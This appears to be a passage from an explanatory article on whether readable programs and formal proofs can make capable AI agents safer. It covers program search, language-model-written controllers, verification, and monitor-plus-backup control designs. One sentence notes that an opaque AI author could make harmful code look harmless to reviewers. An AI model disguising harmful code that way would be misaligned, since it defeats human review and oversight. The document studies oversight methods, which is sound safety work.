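A program that imitates a network can still suggest what to test in the network. In ordinary games of Pong, a policy that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle would behave almost identically, so recorded actions can't show whether a network relies on the ball or the paddle. Delfosse and colleagues found a tree that compared the two paddles, then hid the opponent from separately trained deep networks. The networks' scores collapsed. This is much stronger evidence than the tree alone that those networks relied on the opponent's paddle.

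## Can program search keep up with the most capable agents?

Developers who learn that a Pong agent follows the wrong paddle can fix it before anyone relies on it. Some researchers hope to make much more capable AI systems safe in a similar way. The argument has three steps:

1. If a policy is a readable program, people or verification tools can check it before it runs, then reject or repair it.
2. Developers will choose the program over a neural network only if it works nearly as well and costs little more to produce.
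3. Readable programs therefore make AI safer only where they can compete with neural networks.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) names the two conditions in the second step. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work people want advanced AI for. Training competitiveness, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls "implementation competitiveness", is whether a team ahead of its rivals could use the training method without losing its whole lead. A proposal has to be competitive as well as safe because a safe system that nobody uses does not reduce the danger from other systems.

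Oracle-guided search is at a disadvantage in training competitiveness because the neural agent must be trained before the search for a program can begin. Suppose a team leads its rivals by three months. If the program search takes one month after the network is ready, the team keeps most of its lead, but if it takes six, the lead is gone. Throughout the search, the team also has a working network that it could release instead. Methods that train a program directly on the reward don't require training a neural agent first, and neither do methods in which an existing language model writes the program.

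### Different kinds of task

Programs have matched or beaten neural policies mainly on tasks with a few meaningful inputs, such as Karel, or with ready-made commands, as in MicroRTS. In racing, they were slower than the networks they imitated. The most capable agents today are large language models that can work on a software project for hours, hold conversations and interpret raw images. None of the program searches in the earlier sections produced a policy for such work, so there are no scores to compare. Grandien and colleagues' Atari agents started from images, but a neural network found the objects for them.

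The tasks also differ in what a policy has to contain. A racing policy turns 29 numbers into two, while a software agent has to understand a request such as "make the login page faster" and then read code it has never seen. Without a neural network, a program would need its own rules for interpreting language and code. It could call a language model instead, but a reader couldn't tell from the line `answer = ask_model(request)` what the answer would be.

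### Controllers written by a language model

The best reason for optimism is that language models can now write control policies as ordinary code. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote Python controllers for six Atari games, Flappy Bird and ten simulated robot tasks, without a neural oracle or a purpose-built language.

In the games, the language model receives a list of objects with their positions, sizes and velocities. It writes a function that chooses an action, and the function plays one episode. The model then revises the function based on the score and what happened in the episode. This continues for up to 20 episodes, and the system keeps the best program.

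One early Pong program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stopped within 8 pixels of it. It scored −8. The next version aimed for where the ball would be five steps later:

```
predicted = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
if player.y < predicted - 4:    move down
elif player.y > predicted + 4:  move up
else:                           stay
```

Height values increase towards the bottom of the screen. If the ball is at 100 and falling by 6 per step, and the paddle is at 110, the old program moves the paddle up towards 100, while the new one predicts that the ball will reach 130 and moves the paddle down. The new program scored 18 out of a possible 21. A reader can also see that it ignores the opponent's paddle, so it can't have the fault that Delfosse and colleagues found in their Pong agent.

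| How the agent chooses actions in Pong | Score | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Program from Code to Control | 18 | 11.4 microseconds |
| Language model picks every action (ReAct) | −17 | 1.29 seconds |
| Planning with a game model written by a language model (WorldCoder) | −19 | 46 milliseconds |
| PPO network, 20 million training steps | Above 18 | 76.5 microseconds |

The first three methods used the same language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model did far better by writing a program to play the game than by playing it directly, although a token limit restricted how much it could play. The program also acts about 100,000 times faster than the model.

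The programs scored higher than PPO on three games (Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby) and lower on three others (Pong, Breakout and Freeway). PPO had 20 million environment steps per game, while the search for the Pong program took 25,312. But this comparison leaves out what the language model had already learned from its training text, which probably included a good deal about Atari games. The programs' scores also overstate their typical performance, because each is the median, over three runs, of the best single episode in each run. Overall, 72 percent of the Atari episodes scored below the best one so far in their run.

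In Flappy Bird, a bird flaps to stay in the air and pass through gaps between pipes. The programs survived for the full 20,000 steps of the test, which PPO managed only after 2 million steps of training. Ahmed and colleagues then changed the game's physics in eight ways. All three programs survived four of the changes without modification, including stronger gravity. Refitting the numbers in the programs fixed some of the failures, but reversed gravity would have required a different program.

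For the robots, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a list of 14 quantities, such as forward speed and the combined angle of the back-leg joints. A random search then fitted a weight for each quantity and motor. In the table, "learned planner" is the better of two methods that plan using a physics model written by a language model. CQL is a neural method that learns from stored data, and the "perfect planner" uses the true simulator.

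| Task | Code to Control | Learned planner | CQL | Perfect planner | Distance moved by Code to Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | −69 | −1 | 893 | 212.55 m |
| Swimmer | 321 | −11 | 28 | 318 | 12.83 m |
| Hopper | 1,155 | 57 | 137 | 229 | 1.46 m |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 32 | 278 | 335 | 3.12 m |
| Humanoid | 473 | 299 | 393 | 1,861 | −0.44 m |

The last three tasks give a reward for every step the robot stays upright, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that most of the programs' return came from this reward. HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no such reward, so their scores reflect real movement.

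CQL's scores are too low for a comparison with it to show that the programs compete with good neural policies. If the task versions are comparable, *Code to Control* reaches about half the score of Orfanos and Lelis's six-neuron programs on HalfCheetah and less than a third on Walker2D.

### Can anyone check what the model wrote?

Even these short controllers need careful reading. The Pong program has a comment that the paddle will "hold center position" when there is no ball, but the code leaves it where it is. The Flappy Bird program tests the bird's vertical speed in three places where the result makes no difference, because the bird doesn't flap either way. The HalfCheetah controller has 14 clearly named quantities and six motors, so its behaviour depends on 84 fitted weights.

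A program that could match a frontier agent would presumably be very long. If it had a million lines and a careful reader could check 200 lines an hour, one reading would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. Developers would have to repeat much of that reading after every major revision. Splitting the program into modules would help only if a reader could understand each module without the others.

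The program's author is also an opaque neural network. This matters when readers rely on comments, names and spot checks, because a capable author could make harmful code look harmless. If someone could check the whole program, its author wouldn't matter, since the code does the same thing whoever wrote it. Another AI could help read it, but people would then have to trust that AI.

### Proofs about programs

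*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes relying on mathematical proof, so that nobody has to understand the whole program. AI would discover the algorithms, write them as conventional code and supply a proof that the code meets a human-approved specification. Secure hardware would run only code with a valid proof. A proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. One existing checker is only 300 lines of Python, so people could inspect the checker and leave the program and proof to machines.

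They expect that most of the powerful software deployed this way would not be neural networks, and that replacing the networks would not reduce performance. They think networks learn better because gradients guide the search, but that once training has found a good algorithm, conventional code can run it just as efficiently.

Any neural network can be turned into a program by writing out its multiplications and additions as code. But that code is no easier to verify than the network, and even Orfanos and Lelis's exact translations can run to thousands of branches. Replacing a network with verifiable code requires a program that is much simpler than the network and equally capable, and nothing guarantees that one exists. Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that an AI may need human-level general intelligence to turn all its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too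 late. As an alternative, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest having a second AI extract the knowledge from the first one's weights.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of methods with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Verma and colleagues' smoothness proof for their racing program didn't use a world model, so it couldn't show that the car would stay on the track.

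The policy doesn't have to be readable in this scheme. Dalrymple and colleagues think a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable policy that performs well. In chess, for example, the rules are much simpler than any program that plays well. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that other domains may differ, and that one could instead extract a readable policy and prove it safe.

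The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000.

The approach could help with training competitiveness, because developers could reuse a specification and world model for many AI systems. Most of the cost would come from building them for the first system.

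### Objections to the proofs

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He would use verified software wherever it works better, but expects that it won't for many tasks. He also says that even a small language model has far too many weights for today's verification tools, and that the three-part scheme only moves the problem to the world model, which someone still has to show matches the world.

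Dickson (2024) develops this last objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, using the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that the rover's software was free of certain internal faults, but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for around 20 percent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

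Biology is harder still. In 2022 a leading simulation of a very simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life, so Dickson sees no near-term way to prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless to people. A reader of the post objected that Dalrymple and colleagues propose something narrower, a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. Dickson's objection doesn't apply to that proposal, but their paper also describes an AI that would bound the risk of harm from any given sequence, which would need the kind of biological knowledge he says is missing.

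One of the paper's co-authors replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model doesn't have to be exact, because it can give a range that is sure to contain the true value, such as a temperature below 50 degrees. Monitors can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a safer system when the two differ. This answers the demand for a perfect model, but it doesn't show that anyone can find a range for human behaviour that is both reliable and narrow enough to let a useful system act.

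### Extracting a program from a trained network

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a small working version of the extraction that Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind. (Tegmark is a co-author of this paper too.) Instead of just imitating a network's outputs, their method, called MIPS, examines its internal values:

1. Train the smallest recurrent network that performs the task perfectly.
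2. Simplify its weights without changing what it does.
3. Group its internal values into clusters, and work out which bits or whole numbers they represent.
4. Find the shortest formulas that reproduce each update, and write them as Python.

For example, if a network's memory only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap between them is a multiple of 1.5. Each value is 1.5 times an integer (1, 2, 4 or 5) plus 0.2, so the network is probably storing those integers.

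A network that adds binary numbers had four clusters, which stand for two bits, the output digit and the carry. At each position, the extracted program adds the two input digits and the carry. It outputs 1 if the total is odd and carries 1 if the total is more than 1. Here it adds 3 and 1, starting from the rightmost digit:

| Digit of 3 | Digit of 1 | Carry in | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
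| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output, read from the bottom up, is 100, which is 4 in binary. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones they never tested. Such a proof is the benefit claimed in the safety argument, though people had to do part of this one by hand.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote code from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and together they solved 43. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, so the comparison indicates little about current ones. The 30 tasks that MIPS failed matter more for safety. The benchmark includes only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so in nearly half the cases MIPS couldn't turn a flawless network into a correct program. Some networks were too noisy, and others stored continuous quantities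 that didn't fit into clusters.

The method would also be hard to scale. To decode $b$ bits, it tries all $(2^b)!$ ways of matching $2^b$ clusters to bit patterns, which is 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. Better algorithms could avoid some of this work. The tasks are also very simple, and none involves controlling an agent. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 review of research on the inner workings of networks, still lists frontier-scale models and the limits of human comprehension among the open problems.

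### Programs for smaller parts of a system

A program can make a capable agent safer without replacing it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using verified software for key modules, and say that partial successes such as secure logins and remote off-switches would be useful even if the larger plan fails.

A programmatic policy is well suited to serve as a backup controller. The reply to the critics describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which a network normally controls the system. Before each action, a monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. If not, the backup takes over.

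Suppose a cart is moving towards a wall at 6 metres per second, and the backup program can slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second. The program can therefore stop the cart within 6²/(2 × 2) = 9 metres. The network proposes holding the cart's speed for another tenth of a second, which would cover 0.6 metres.

| Distance to wall | Distance after the proposed action | Decision |
|---|---|---|
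| 10.0 m | 9.4 m | Allow it |
| 9.4 m | 8.8 m | Backup brakes now |

The cart stops at least 0.4 metres from the wall, regardless of how the network picks its actions. The check is a line of arithmetic that anyone can read. But if the braking estimate is too cautious, the backup brakes earlier than it needs to. For example, if the brakes can really slow the cart by 3 metres per second every second, the cart needs only 6 metres to stop, and the backup brakes about three metres too early.

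The backup can be much slower than the network because it rarely has control. Verma and colleagues' hand-written racing controller was very slow but never crashed. To serve as the backup, it would have to recover from the speeds and positions that a fast network gets into, which its own cautious laps didn't test.

This design works best when a few measurements determine whether a situation is safe. For an agent that writes software, a short program could block connections to any server not on an approved list. But the program couldn't detect harmful code that the agent sends to an approved server.
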